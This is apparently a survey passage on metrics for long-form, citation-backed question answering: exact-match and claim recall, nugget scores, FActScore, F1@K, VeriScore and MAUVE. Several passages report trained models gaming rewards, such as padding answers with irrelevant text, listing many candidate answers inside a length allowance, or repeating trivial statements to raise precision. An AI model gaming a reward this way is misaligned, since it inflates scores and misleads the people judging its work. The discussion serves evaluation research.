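With the correctness reward alone, exact-match recall rose by about one point and citation recall fell by 28 points. Huang and colleagues explain that the model writes more to capture more of the expected answers. On ASQA, though, the model trained only on citations wrote answers just as long, so the extra length may not come from the correctness reward. Training limited ASQA answers to five sentences, which left little room for padding. The effect is clearer on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists. There the correctness reward alone raised recall from 17.5 to 23.1 and lowered precision from 20.7 to 18.1 as the lists got longer.

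Experiments on short-answer questions show what can happen with fewer limits. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, rewarded a model for the share of the accepted answer's words that appeared in its own answer. The model learned to add a lot of irrelevant text. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × accepted length)), 0), 4)

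Under this formula, an answer can be up to eight times as long as the accepted one without penalty. Each doubling after that adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the accepted answer is two words long, the model can write 16 words without penalty, which is enough to list several candidates. The model learned to list candidates within this limit.

Wu and colleagues' third method used another language model as a judge to give the reward, and it scored 34.7 and 19.5 points higher than the other two methods. A model from the same family also judged the results, so the comparison probably favors the third method. They still used word recall as the main score when comparing with other systems, even though they had found that a model could exploit it.

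*A²Search* (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers. Its reward combines a fixed part with a part that depends on F1, which falls as wrong answers are added. When F1 made up 20% of the reward, a model could get at least 0.8 however many wrong answers it added, and it quickly learned to list many answers. At 80%, it tended to give only a few. A weight of 40% produced a moderate number.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instead rewards recall on questions with several accepted answers and precision on questions with only one. Rewarding precision discourages a model from inventing readings of a clear question, but almost all ASQA questions have several accepted answers, so the reward on ASQA would still almost always be recall alone.

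String matching is still used as a reward. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives the final answer a reward of 1 if it contains the accepted answer as a substring and 0 if it doesn't. Other rewards cover how the model collects evidence, but this one doesn't penalize an answer for also including wrong alternatives.

Peng and colleagues use an answer-quality score, such as exact match, at several stages of training. A corrected answer enters the training data only if it scores at least 0.45 for answer quality and 0.8 for citations, and beats the first attempt on both. For an ASQA question with two readings, an answer must contain at least one of the short answers to reach 0.45 on exact match. The reinforcement learning stage then rewards answers that pass similar thresholds. Their main correctness result on ASQA is also exact-match recall, 43.1 compared with 41.3 for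 GPT-4.

For citations, Peng and colleagues used one model to give the reward in training and a different one for the final test, so that the system couldn't do well on the test just by learning the first model's mistakes. Exact match has no second version to test with. If a model learns to name an extra date just in case, its score rises in both training and the test, so an increase of two or three points could come from better answers or from more guesses.

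One of their experiments suggests that most of the gain here was real. They trained the same model on ELI5, which has no short answers to match, and tested it on ASQA. It scored 42.3, compared with 40.2 for the original model with two worked examples in its prompt and 43.1 after training on ASQA itself. About two of the three points therefore came without any training on ASQA's short answers. The remaining point is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.5.

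## Correctness as covered claims: claim recall on ELI5

ELI5 has no accepted short answers to search for, so Gao and colleagues turned each question's human answer into a list of short claims for ALCE. Claim recall is the share of these claims that a system's answer implies.

### How to compute claim recall

First, a language model reads the question and the human answer and writes three claims that the answer supports. Gao and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and gave it three examples they wrote by hand. Each claim is usually one sentence, and the average length is 14 words. Every system's answer to a question is scored on the same three claims.

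Next, the program passes the system's answer and one claim at a time to TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which outputs 1 if it predicts that the answer implies the claim. The answer's score is the fraction of the three claims for which TRUE outputs 1, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The system's score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

One of ALCE's ELI5 questions asks why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella when a sweet called Cookie Dough Bites is fine to eat. The table compares the three claims from the Reddit answer with one system's answer. The last column gives the verdicts a careful reader would probably reach, though the TRUE model's verdicts could differ.

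| Claim from the Reddit answer | Closest point in the system's answer | Implied? |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating raw cookie dough carries the risk of salmonella infection." | People should avoid raw dough because of salmonella. | Yes |
| "Salmonella is a bacteria found in eggs." | The egg is usually pasteurized and unlikely to make anyone sick. | No |
| "Cookie Dough Bites are safe to eat since they do not contain eggs." | They are safe because they use pasteurized egg and heat-treated flour. | No |

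The answer scores 1/3 because it agrees with the Reddit user that the sweet is safe but gives a different reason. Claim recall counts the Reddit user's reason as correct and doesn't test whether either reason is true.

ChatGPT's average of 12.0 on ELI5 means that its answers covered about 360 of the 3,000 claims for 1,000 questions. At least about 640 answers scored zero, and more did if some answers covered two or three claims. A zero is therefore the normal result for a single answer and is weak evidence about its quality.

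### How sound the claims and the matching are

Gao and colleagues checked all 120 claims for 40 random questions and judged 112 of them (93%) relevant to the question and faithful to the human answer.

A claim can pass this test and still not be worth looking for in an answer. One hand-written example in the prompt is the question "How do we hear differences in sound besides volume and pitch?" Two of its three claims define volume and pitch, which the question excludes. Another example is about how Shia and Sunni Islam differ, and one of its claims is that Muhammad died in 632. An answer could explain the difference well and still lose a third of its score for leaving out the year.

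A claim can also be faithful to the human answer but false. One ELI5 question asks how people can tell whether a sound comes from in front of them or behind them. The Reddit answer explains how the two ears locate sounds and concludes that people can't tell front from back, and the third claim repeats this conclusion. But people usually can, partly because the outer ear changes sounds from the two directions in different ways. An answer that correctly explained this would get no credit for the third claim.

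For the second check, Gao and colleagues decided by hand whether 40 answers implied their 120 claims. TRUE's output matched their decisions 80.0% of the time.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the ALCE paper, makes this figure less reassuring. Suppose TRUE were wrong 20% of the time both when an answer implied the claim and when it didn't. If the true share of implied claims were t, the measured share would be

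0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t

This can't fall below 0.2, so even a system whose answers implied none of the claims would score about 20. But ChatGPT scored 12.0, and LLaMA-13B, a weaker model, scored 3.9. Either TRUE's errors are mostly failures to detect claims that the answers do imply, or the 40 answers in the check were unlike the answers that received these scores.

If the 120 pairs resembled ChatGPT's answers, TRUE marked about 14 of them as implied. It made 24 errors. If all 24 were missed matches, the researchers must have found 38 implied claims, or 32%, well over twice what TRUE found. If instead half of TRUE's 14 matches were false, it missed 17 real ones, and the researchers found 24 implied claims, or 20%. In that case, a program that always answered "not implied" would also have made 24 errors and reached 80% accuracy. Claim recall may still rank systems correctly if the missed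 matches affect them about equally, but a score of 12 should not be taken to mean that the answers cover 12% of the claims.

Gao and colleagues also compared claim recall with ROUGE-L. The table lists ChatGPT twice, first with the top five passages from the search and then with five passages the researchers picked from the top 100 because they covered the most claims.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Claim recall |
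|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved passage, copied | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT, top five passages | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| ChatGPT, five best passages | 21.2 | 21.3 |

Copying a passage scores almost as well as ChatGPT's answer on ROUGE-L, but only a quarter as high on claim recall. Better passages raise ChatGPT's claim recall by more than nine points and its ROUGE-L by less than one. Part of the rise in claim recall is expected, because the researchers used the same claims to choose the passages and to score the answers. Even so, claim recall clearly responds to what an answer contains, while ROUGE-L hardly does.

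Later work suggests that the matching step matters a great deal. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared models on much the same task, checking whether a source text supports a claim. Two of the best had similar accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%, weighting supported and unsupported claims equally). Yet on five of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either labeled unsupported. Replacing one checker with another of similar accuracy could therefore change which answers get credit.

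*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) compared three ways to find the facts that a text leaves out. When people checked the results, a method based on an entailment model did worst. The best method prompted a language model to find the missing facts in one step.

In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) tested claim recall on articles that systems had written from videos. Claim recall had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with people's quality ratings, compared with 0.67 for the researchers' own coverage score. They describe the two scores as the same in principle, so the gap presumably comes from how the programs judged and counted matches. The test covered only three versions of one system on ten topics, and on another set of video articles the researchers' own score had a correlation of −0.20. On reports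 written from text, their score had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgments of coverage, compared with −0.17 for ROUGE-L.

### One person's answer as the standard

The main problem is that all three claims come from a single Reddit answer, which better matching would not solve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the claims may not cover every possible answer to an open question.

In another ALCE example, the question is how firms like Snapchat and Uber can be worth so much without making a profit, and whether their investors expect to be repaid within some years. The three claims are that such firms need to build a brand and a user base before they bring in advertisements, that early advertisements can put users off, and that Uber is spending heavily to improve its service. The system answers that investors back risky firms in the hope of a large return, that the high valuations reflect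 future revenue, and that investors do expect a return within some years. This answer is reasonable and covers repayment, which none of the claims mention, but on a strict reading it scores zero because it makes none of the three claims.

In ALCE, the top 100 passages retrieved for each ELI5 question, about 10,000 words in total, covered only 31.8% of the claims from the Reddit answers. On ASQA, the top 100 passages contained 78.4% of the accepted short answers. The search, which matches words, may not have found the passages containing some of the missing ELI5 claims, and TRUE probably failed to detect others that were in the retrieved passages. A Reddit user answering from general knowledge can also make points that no web page makes in quite the same way.

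Systems that keep to their sources are therefore at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues, who used ALCE's scores as training rewards, found that the top five passages covered only 9.1% of the claims for their ELI5 questions. They rewarded covered claims on ELI5 in the same way as short answers on ASQA. Training raised the share of sentences supported by the cited passages from 49.7% to 60.9%, but claim recall fell from 12.0 to 11.5. They suggest that the correctness reward was too small and that some of the claims were wrong. The system probably also had little to gain from using its passages better, since they covered so few of the claims.

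### Longer lists of facts

One remedy is to take the facts from many sources instead of one answer. This idea goes back to a 2003 contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's staff read the relevant documents, listed the facts that a good answer should contain, called "nuggets", and marked the essential ones as "vital".

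*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automated the method with GPT-4o. The model processes all the relevant documents for a question, updating a list of up to 30 facts of at most 12 words each as it goes. It then labels each fact "vital" or "okay" (useful but not necessary), and the program keeps the top 20. For each answer, the model labels each fact as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports. The lists averaged nearly 19 facts per question, compared with three claims in ALCE.

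The researchers tested this on 45 systems and 56 questions from the 2024 contest, for which NIST's staff had also judged the answers. When people edited the lists and did the matching, the rank correlation between their ranking of the systems and the automatic one was 0.89. When people also wrote the lists from scratch, it was 0.73. For single questions, the average correlation was only between 0.36 and 0.54, so the automatic score is much better at ranking systems over a whole test than at showing which answers to a given question are best.

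When people edited the lists of facts and GPT-4o did only the matching, the average correlation per question rose from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-4o was stricter than people when matching against the same edited lists, judging 27% of the facts fully supported, compared with 36% for people.

The 2025 contest used longer requests, and Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a second score for them. It splits each request into smaller topics, assigns every fact to a topic, and counts a topic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its facts. Their example is a request about the effects of sport on society, with these five facts:

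| Fact | Topic | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal (vital) | Athletes' pay | Full |
| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride (vital) | Culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay and media rights (vital) | Business | Partial |
| Sport builds community identity | Society | Full |
| Big leagues profit most from broadcasting and merchandise | Business | None |

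The answer fully supports one of the three vital facts, so it scores 1/3 on the main measure. It covers two of the four topics, which gives it 1/2. An answer that made a different point about pay would still cover that topic if the point was on the list. This partly solves the problem with the Snapchat question.

Scores based on longer lists still don't match readers' preferences very closely. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) applied the method to comparisons from a website where people judge two models' answers, using an average of 12.5 facts per comparison. In the 1,714 comparisons where people preferred the first answer, that answer also had the higher fact score in only 54.7%.

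### Weights and rubrics

Claim recall gives a central explanation and a passing detail the same weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this matters. They collected model-written answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o make two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false. They scored all three versions on the share of all listed facts they covered and on the share of vital facts.

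| Type of question | Facts counted | Original | Key information removed | Key information false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expected answer | All | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| One expected answer | Vital only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | All | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

For questions with one expected answer, removing the key information cuts the ordinary score by 31% and the vital-only score by 48%. For open-ended questions, which are closer to ELI5, the drops are 24% and 27%, so counting only vital facts makes little difference. Wanner and colleagues explain that it is often unclear which fact in an open-ended answer matters most. The model labelled about ten facts as vital per open-ended question, and three per question for the others. Removing the information also made the answers shorter, which may explain part of each drop.

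Making the key information false hardly changes either score on open-ended questions, because the rest of the answer still covers the other facts. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, therefore measure contradictions as well as coverage. A language model splits the reference answer into points and gives each a weight w of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). It then gives the system's answer a mark m of 1, 0.5 or 0 for each point, depending on whether the answer covers it fully, partly or not at all:

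coverage = Σ(m × w) / Σw

A separate penalty adds up the weights of the points that the answer contradicts and divides by the same total.

In the cookie dough example, suppose the claim about Cookie Dough Bites has a weight of 3, the claim about salmonella risk 2, and the claim about eggs 1. The system's answer fully covers the salmonella claim and half covers the claim about Cookie Dough Bites, since it agrees that they are safe. Its coverage is (2 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.58, compared with a claim recall of 0.33. But it contradicts the claim that Cookie Dough Bites contain no eggs, so its penalty is 3/6 = 0.5. The weights make the score finer, but we can't tell from them whether the Reddit user or the system is right about the eggs.

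Yu and colleagues report gains on most of their ten tasks. On questions about financial documents, their coverage score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with a ranking of the answers, compared with −0.19 for ROUGE-L and 0.12 for a yes/no checklist made from the question alone. On questions that draw on several documents, its correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.33 for a simple five-level grade. However, the ranking came from GPT-4o instead of people. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so some of the correlation may only reflect its consistency with itself.

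In other work, people choose the criteria. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes lists in which experts mark facts as "must have", "should have" or "avoid", and an answer loses credit for including an "avoid" fact. *Autorubric* (2026) describes the rubrics, or lists of weighted grading criteria, of ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Master's and PhD students wrote 931 criteria, about 14 per question, each with a weight from 1 to 3. ResearcherBench uses the coverage formula above, but without half marks. With so many criteria, a minor one changes an answer's score by about four points, compared with 33 points for each claim in ALCE.

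These formulas all add up separate points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that this assumes each criterion contributes independently to the quality of an answer. That is often untrue for explanations. If an answer gets the main cause wrong, three correct details about its effects may help the reader very little, but they still earn points.

Good lists also take a long time to write. NIST's staff needed about two and a half hours per question to write the facts from scratch, and about an hour to edit a draft from GPT-4o. At those rates, ALCE's 1,000 ELI5 questions would take about 2,500 hours from scratch or 1,000 hours with drafts. ALCE's three claims per question already exist and can be reused without extra work, which is probably why newer systems still report scores based on them. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), for example, measures correctness on ELI5 with the same three-claim method.

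## Counting false statements: factual precision

Exact-match recall and claim recall measure how much of the expected content an answer contains, and false statements barely affect either score. Suppose a system answers "When did the US break away from England?" with: "Congress met in Boston and declared independence on July 2, 1776. Thomas Paine signed the peace treaty for the US on September 3, 1783, and Britain paid the new country ten million pounds." Exact-match recall is 1 because the answer contains both expected dates. But Congress met in Philadelphia, Paine did not sign the treaty, and Britain paid no such sum.

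Factual precision is sensitive to these errors. A program splits the answer into individual statements, checks each one against a trusted source, and calculates the share that the source supports.

| Statement | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Congress met in Boston. | No |
| Congress declared independence on July 2, 1776. | Yes |
| The date of the peace treaty was September 3, 1783. | Yes |
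| Thomas Paine signed the peace treaty for the US. | No |
| Britain paid the new country ten million pounds. | No |

The answer's precision is 2/5 = 0.40. Factual precision also penalizes the earlier answer that called both dates a myth, although that answer got full marks on exact-match recall.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built the first widely used version. They score statements instead of sentences because a sentence is often partly right: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If an answer contains N statements and the source supports S of them, then

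precision = S / N

A system's FActScore is its average factual precision over only the questions it answers. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They therefore tested the score on short biographies, which consist mostly of checkable facts, with Wikipedia as the source.

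People checked the biographies first, at about $4 each. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The researchers then automated the process. One language model splits the text into statements, a search program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model decides whether each statement is true. The best automatic version came within two points of the human score for each system they tested.

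The software that Min (2023) released also has a penalty for very short answers, which is not in the paper's formula. If an answer has n statements and n is 10 or less, the program multiplies its precision by

penalty = exp(1 − 10/n)

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains the reason for the penalty. Without it, an answer consisting of one correct fact scores 100%, while a long answer with 99 correct facts out of 100 scores 99%. The penalty is harsh for answers with few statements. It multiplies the score by 0.37 when there are five, so the answer above falls from 0.40 to 0.15. The 15-word answer that gives only the two dates, both correct, falls from 1 to 0.02. ChatGPT's biographies had about one statement for every four or five words, so its 40-word ASQA answers in ALCE would contain about nine statements and lose about a tenth of their score.

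### Why precision alone favors short, cautious answers

Suppose a system writes down the facts it is most likely to get right first. If the i-th statement has probability qᵢ of being right, the expected precision of an answer with n statements is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

This average falls as the probabilities fall. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the expected precision is 0.98 after one statement and 0.88 after four, so stopping after the first statement maximizes precision. Declining difficult questions also raises precision, because declined questions are left out of the average across questions. ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure. It declined 14% of the requests, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined fewer than 1%.

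Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To find out whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put an error in the first sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). They conclude that the model runs out of facts it knows well.

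Short answers can still be imprecise, though. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a model that was trained to prefer the shortest answers. It made very few statements but still had poor precision. Shortening an answer improves precision only if the model leaves out the doubtful statements.

Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of statements and the share of questions the model declined next to the score. In their automatic test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same precision (73.1% and 71.6%), but GPT-4 made 61 statements per biography and ChatGPT 37. GPT-4's biographies therefore contained roughly 44 supported facts each, compared with 26 in ChatGPT's.

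### F1@K: adding a target for the number of facts

LongFact, a 2024 benchmark from Google DeepMind, puts both sides into one number, called F1@K. It asks for long answers about concepts and objects in 38 topics, and its checking program, SAFE, looks up each statement with Google Search. K is the number of supported statements an answer needs for full recall:

recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K combines precision and recall@K with the same formula as the F1 in ROUGE-L.

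Recall means something different here than in ALCE's scores. There is no list of expected content, so any K supported statements give full recall, even if they miss the point of the question.

As long as S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (N + K). As with ROUGE-L, adding a statement then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and only precision matters, so another statement helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the existing statements are on average. The score therefore rewards answers just long enough to contain K supported statements.

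One short answer to the ELI5 question about how jellyfish function without brains contains six statements, all supported. A longer answer contains 30, of which 24 are supported.

| Score | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Precision with FActScore's penalty | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| F1@6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| F1@21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| F1@64 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The short answer wins for any K up to 7 and the long one from 8 upwards, although neither text has changed.

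In the LongFact results summarized in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo had an F1@64 of 95.0 and an F1@178 of 66.4. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. Together, these two scores correspond to about 39 supported statements per answer.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted F1@K to questions like those in ELI5. A good explanation may contain comparisons, advice and examples that no source could confirm. FActScore and SAFE would check even one answer's comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, whereas VeriScore extracts only statements that a source could confirm or refute. Human raters preferred its lists of statements to SAFE's 93% of the time.

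VeriScore sets K for each dataset to the median number of statements extracted from all the models' answers, which is 21 for ELI5. GPT-4's ELI5 answers had 1.71 checkable statements per sentence, so a similar answer would need at least 12 sentences for full recall. This is probably longer than the average Reddit answer of about 130 words. Longer answers can score much higher. On ELI5, a version of GPT-3.5 that averaged 16 sentences per answer scored 62.9, while another that averaged under nine scored 42.8. Song and colleagues say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

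This choice of K also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding several wordy models raises K, which lowers the score of every model that falls short of it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead defines K as the median number of *supported* statements. That is a lower target, so its scores should be a little higher.

### How far the counts can be trusted

How the program splits the text can change the score a great deal. In the example about US independence, if the program leaves each clause whole, it gets three false statements and the precision is 0. If it splits the text into the five statements in the table, the precision is 2/5 = 0.40. If it also lists "Congress declared independence" and "There was a peace treaty", the precision is 4/7 = 0.57.

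*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared six splitting methods on the same biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of statements faithful to the text ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, and the FActScore changed too. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced both the splitter and the checker with open models. The GPT-4 biographies that had scored 73.1 and 59.9 with the two original setups now scored 50.1. The ten models ranked in the same order as with the first original setup, but the second had put ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4. The scores are much better for ranking models than for measuring how accurate each one is.

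Splitters now rarely distort what a text says. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 statements by hand and found only one that misrepresented the original and 13 that were unclear on their own. Formatting can still cause errors. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) found that FActScore's splitter breaks up numbered lists, and in one case it turned an item's number into the "fact" that a customer's PIN was 5. How finely to split is still an open question, and *TriQua* and *ElementCheck*, both from August 2026, propose new methods.

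A system can also raise its precision with trivial or repeated statements. A biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE*, and models trained to write such text easily passed 80%. *CORE* therefore keeps only statements that don't imply one another and gives more weight to the informative ones. This filtering makes little difference on ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that it changed scores by less than 2% for most splitting methods and by almost 4% for one. Repetition is therefore mainly a risk when researchers use precision as a training reward.

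A true statement may also be counted as false because the source lacks the fact. Min and colleagues checked 30 statements about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and found three confirmed elsewhere on the web. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names the director of one of his films, but FActScore counts this as an error because the name is on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for what is still unsupported. They compared three methods' judgments of 786 statements from biographies with those of people who could use the whole internet.

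| Method | Source | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google Search | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Even with a web search, "unsupported" rarely means "false". Song and colleagues had people compare 320 statements with the search results for each. The results supported 176, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for 135. VeriScore counts all 144 in the last two groups as unsupported. This affects explanations most, because search results seldom state what caused what. ELI5 statements averaged 12 words, compared with seven for biographies, and longer statements are harder to confirm.

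Finally, the checker makes mistakes even with the right passages. Lage and Ostermann had four open models check the same statements that people had already checked. InstructGPT's biographies, which people had scored at 42.5, got between 42.8 and 67.1 depending on the model. *MedScore* (2025) found that the choice of checking method also greatly changed the scores of medical answers. Bang and colleagues checked 500 statements by hand and found that their program, which uses only Wikipedia, agreed with people 76.8% of the time. In 15.4% of cases, it missed evidence that was there.

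### Recent scores and versions

In VeriScore's 2024 comparison of 16 models, GPT-4o scored highest on ELI5 with 71.7, followed by GPT-4 with 70.7 and the best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, with 64.9. Gemma 2B scored lowest, with 28.8. Current models are probably more accurate, but results are hard to compare across years. GPT-4o scored 90.5% to 94.5% on biographies in 2025, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4 in 2023, but part of the gap comes from BAFE's wider search for evidence.

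FActScore and its successors are still in use. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports precision, recall@K and F1@K for models trained to be more factual. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore with GPT-5 extracting and checking the statements. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (July 2026), a benchmark, separates missing statements from wrong ones. An answer gets 1 point for meeting a requirement, part of a point for partly meeting it, 0 for leaving it out, and a negative score for contradicting it.

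### Why the ASQA and ELI5 tables leave it out

Factual precision would suit ASQA fairly well, since ASQA's answers are mostly names and dates from Wikipedia. It would suit ELI5 less well. Min and colleagues say that FActScore is not suitable for open-ended or debatable content, and VeriScore, which was designed for such content, didn't exist when ALCE came out in 2023.

Cost may be another reason. Song and colleagues paid $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, to score 400 of GPT-4o's answers with commercial models, although they also trained free models to do the same job. The string search used for exact-match recall costs nothing.

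The scores are also harder to reuse. Researchers often copy older systems' scores from ALCE, which works because the short answers, claims and entailment model stay the same. Google's search results change over time, as Bang and colleagues note, and commercial models do too, so a new system's precision may not be comparable with a figure from two years earlier. FActScore avoids part of this problem by using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from April 2023.

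ALCE's citation scores also penalize some false statements, because they measure whether the cited passages support each sentence. An answer that invents a payment of ten million pounds would score lower unless one of its cited passages contained the same error.

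## Fluency as similarity to human text: MAUVE

The correctness scores don't measure how well an answer reads, and a bare list of dates can get full marks on exact-match recall. ALCE therefore adds MAUVE as a fluency score. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduced the score for open-ended generation, in which a language model continues a web page, news article or story from its first few words. No single continuation is right, so a word-by-word comparison with the original would mean little. MAUVE instead compares a large set of machine texts with a large set of human texts.

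MAUVE falls if the model writes things that people hardly ever write, as in the repetitive jellyfish answer from one of Fan and colleagues' language models, or if it never writes things that people often write. Only the first problem is a lack of fluency in the everyday sense. A system that opens every answer with "There are several possible answers" may produce good paragraphs, but people open theirs in many other ways.

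### From texts to a score

The program first turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pillutla and colleagues use GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and take its internal state after the last word. This state is a list of 1,280 numbers. Texts that GPT-2 processes in similar ways get similar embeddings.

Next, the k-means algorithm sorts all the texts, human and machine together, into clusters with similar embeddings. The original experiments used 5,000 machine texts per system and 500 clusters. The program then works out what share of the human texts is in each cluster, and does the same for the machine texts. This gives two histograms, P for human and Q for machine. If cluster 17 holds 2% of the human texts and 5% of the machine texts, then P₁₇ = 0.02 and Q₁₇ = 0.05.

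To compare histograms, the program uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one histogram, R, stands in for another, P:

KL(P ‖ R) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Rⱼ)

The sum runs over the clusters, and the logarithm is the natural one. The result is 0 if the histograms are identical and infinite if P has texts in a cluster where R has none. Some clusters may contain only human texts or only machine texts, so a direct comparison of P and Q could easily come out infinite. The program therefore compares each of them with a mixture of the two, in which λ is the weight of the human histogram:

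R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

- x = exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R))
- y = exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R))

The x value is low if the machine writes a lot of text that people don't, and the y value is low if people write a lot of text that the machine doesn't. The scaling constant c is 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve, with its two ends extended straight to the axes. The score is 1 only if the two histograms are the same.

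Suppose there are just two clusters. Half of the human texts fall in each, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while the machine texts split 80 to 20, so Q = (0.8, 0.2). An even mixture is R = (0.65, 0.35), and

- KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.35) = 0.054
- KL(P ‖ R) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.35) = 0.047

Multiplying by −5 and taking the exponential gives the point (0.76, 0.79). The table adds two other mixtures.

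| λ | Mixture R | KL(Q ‖ R) | KL(P ‖ R) | Point (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.725, 0.275) | 0.015 | 0.113 | (0.93, 0.57) |
| 0.50 | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.054 | 0.047 | (0.76, 0.79) |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.113 | 0.011 | (0.57, 0.94) |

The area under the whole curve is about 0.88, or 88 on ALCE's scale. In this example, a system that puts 80% of its answers where people put only half of theirs still gets a score that looks high.

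MAUVE measures how closely a system's answers, taken together, resemble the reference answers. Each answer only adds one to the count in one cluster, so MAUVE can't score a single answer or show which ones read badly. It also doesn't check spelling, grammar or sense. If the references are chatty Reddit posts, a system that writes careful, formal prose may well score lower than one that writes like a Reddit user.

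### The evidence for MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues first tested MAUVE on cases where the right order was already known. Always picking the most likely next word tends to produce repetitive text, which scored 0.02 out of 1. Ordinary random sampling from the same model scored 0.88, and nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely words at each step, scored 0.94. People also preferred nucleus sampling to ordinary sampling. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the score rose with size from 0.878 to 0.940, again matching the order of the human ratings.

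They then recruited 214 crowdworkers to compare texts of up to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. The texts came from people and from eight systems: the four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods. Each pair of sources got 90 ratings. MAUVE's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.952 for how human-like the texts were, 0.857 for how sensible and 0.810 for how interesting. The correlations for perplexity, the usual alternative at the time, were 0.810, 0.738 and 0.643.

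With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.952 means that the two orders are nearly the same, for example with two pairs of neighbours swapped. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) generated new texts with the same eight systems and reused the human ratings. At the same text length, the lowest correlations for MAUVE were 0.881, 0.833 and 0.643. The paper's own score, also called SOL, reached at least 0.952, 0.929 and 0.762 with the same GPT-2 embeddings. MAUVE therefore still agreed fairly well with the human ratings on a second try, though not quite as well as in the original paper.

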